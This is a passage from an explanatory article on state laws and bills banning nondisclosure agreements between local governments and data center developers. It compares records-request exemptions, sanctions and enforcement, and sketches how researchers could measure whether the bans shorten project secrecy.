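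Pennsylvania's Right-to-Know Law is more demanding on this point. Apart from trade secrets, it protects commercial or financial information only if the information is confidential and its release would cause "substantial harm" to the company's competitive position. Amazon and Microsoft would have trouble claiming that releasing their names would cause such harm, since both have said they no longer need NDAs with local governments.

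The Pennsylvania law also treats contracts about an agency's income, spending or property as financial records, which agencies can't withhold under the trade-secret exemption. A township that has signed a contract to sell land to a developer should therefore have to release the contract, even if the developer objects.

But residents may need the documents before the signing, and Pennsylvania agencies can withhold internal deliberations about a decision they haven't made. They can also withhold some appraisals and feasibility estimates until they decide to go ahead with a land deal. Another exemption covers building plans that would expose weak points in electrical, ventilation or water systems. It would reasonably protect a drawing of a data center's cooling pipes, but probably not the total amount of water that runs through them.

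A public records request also takes time. A Pennsylvania agency has five business days to answer and can give itself another 30 days. If it refuses, the requester can appeal to the state's Office of Open Records, which normally has 30 days to decide. That adds up to about 67 days even if the requester appeals immediately, and either side can then go to court. Project Jupiter's tax agreements were public for four days before the vote.

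How the exemptions apply to data centers will depend on rulings in each state. The Kentucky attorney general's decisions on Mason County and Maysville are a poor guide, because they rest on an exemption for a business's prospective location rather than the one for trade secrets.

### What a violation costs, and who would notice

The sanctions in these rules differ in who pays and in who has to act before anything happens.

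| Sanction | Where | Who pays | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NDA is void | Delaware law | The company, which loses the promise | An official who speaks, or a resident who asks for records |
| Fine of up to $1,000 | Michigan and Ohio bills | The official who signed | The state attorney general |
| No local approval | New Jersey and Wisconsin bills | The developer | The local body deciding on the project |
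| No sales tax exemption | Pennsylvania House bill | The company | The state Department of Revenue |

Voiding the contract does the company almost no harm. It is unclear what happens when the promise of secrecy is a single clause in a longer contract, such as a land sale or a tax agreement. The Utah Legislature's bill would have removed the forbidden clause and kept the rest of the contract. Neither the synopsis of Delaware's law nor WBOC's report covers this case, so a Delaware company might argue that its contract is not a "nondisclosure agreement".

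A refused permit is the penalty that would hurt a developer most. But local officials would have to refuse it, and they may have signed the NDA themselves and may want the data center. David Sanko, who heads Pennsylvania's state association of township supervisors, told Meyer that officials can feel pressure to approve a project once work on the site has begun. They would feel similar pressure not to cancel a project over an NDA that was discovered late.

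The tax penalty doesn't have that problem, because a state revenue department would apply it. Huangpu describes Representative Joe Ciresi's bill as limiting Pennsylvania's sales tax exemption to data centers that pledge not to use NDAs. The bill passed the House 171 to 31 but was still in a Senate committee in August. According to Meyer, the exemption could cost the state more than $2 billion by mid-2031. The state would therefore gain money by catching a false pledge.

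Delaware couldn't copy this with its tax credit for companies that create jobs. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 310* (2026), signed on August 26, excludes large energy users from that credit, so they have no credit to lose.

A penalty deters less when violations often go undiscovered. If residents discover one forbidden NDA in ten, a $1,000 fine costs an official an average of $100 per violation. A company with $60 million of Pennsylvania sales tax at stake would lose an average of $6 million, which is enough for its lawyers to take the rule seriously.

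Forbidden NDAs are hard to find because the people who know about them have agreed to say nothing. Records requests are the most practical way to find them, but they won't turn up a private agreement if no public body has a copy. Utah's bill gave a county 30 days to post a forbidden agreement online. That would mostly have caught counties that made an honest mistake, since a county that knowingly broke the law would be unlikely to post the agreement.

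Going to court is difficult too. The Pennsylvania order gives residents no right to sue over a violation. In Delaware, a resident who isn't a party to an NDA might struggle to persuade a court to rule on it. Requesting the records the NDA covers would be simpler. If the county refuses, the resident can ask the state attorney general to decide whether the refusal was lawful, or sue for the records.

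A state can enforce a disclosure duty without uncovering a secret, because anyone can notice that a required report is missing. One of the data center bills that passed Pennsylvania's House and stalled in the Senate combined annual reporting with penalties of $10,000 a day, according to The Next Web's *Pennsylvania just made itself one of the hardest US states to build*. A company that never reported would owe $3.65 million a year, which is small for a multibillion-dollar campus but much larger than the fines for signing an NDA.

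### The evidence so far

There is no good example yet of a project that became public sooner because of either measure. In Delaware, the two best-known proposals were public before the ban. One, the Delaware City campus, had already drawn enough opposition for county and state officials to propose new rules. The other, a three-building data center at the White Clay Center, became public when the developer, Shelbourne, filed plans with New Castle County in 2025.

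The Shelbourne project is on hold, but not because the ban passed. Spotlight Delaware found an email showing an agreement to pause the project. The email was dated June 10, 2026, a day before the state Senate passed the ban and two weeks before the House did. Neighbors had objected to the likely noise and the use of water and energy. The agreement isn't binding, so Shelbourne could still build.

Pennsylvania's order changed several things at once, which makes the effect of its NDA clause hard to isolate. If a project first becomes public on the state's new map, the disclosure is due to the map. If developers withdraw proposals, they may be reacting to the stricter permit rules, which the Shapiro administration expects to discourage speculative projects. The pledges by Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI to give up NDAs with local governments could also reduce secrecy, whether or not a state has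 a ban.

For each project, a useful study would record when the company first contacted a public body, when residents learned that a data center was planned, when they learned the end user's name and the expected power and water use, and when officials first held a binding vote. These dates would show how long the project stayed secret and whether residents had time to respond before the vote.

The researchers would then compare states with and without bans, before and after the bans began. Suppose the average delay fell from 14 months to 8 in states with a ban, and from 13 to 11 in similar states without one. The best estimate of the ban's effect would be a 4-month reduction, which is the 6-month drop in states with a ban minus the 2-month drop in the others. The comparison group matters because the company pledges could explain the 2-month drop that both groups share.

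The study would have to find projects through public bodies' records of first contacts, since news reports would miss those that companies abandoned before they became public. The researchers would have to count how many companies made inquiries in each state, because a ban that drove developers away could make the remaining projects look more open. They would also have to choose carefully what to count as a project. The Pennsylvania Governor's Office wrote in the order that regulators had permit applications related to 20 proposed data center facilities, but in its announcement the same day, it counted 15 projects with at least one application.

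Delaware is too small to provide an answer by itself. The Delaware City campus would be the state's first large-scale data center, according to WHYY. If the delays typically vary by about 8 months around the average, a simple comparison would need about 63 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-month difference. A reliable estimate probably won't be possible until several larger states pass bans.

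Researchers could find out much sooner whether officials are obeying the ban by repeating Bonds and Newby's Virginia survey in Delaware. The state has only three counties and fewer than 60 municipalities, so researchers could ask all of them, along with the state's agencies, for every data center NDA they have signed since the governor approved the law.
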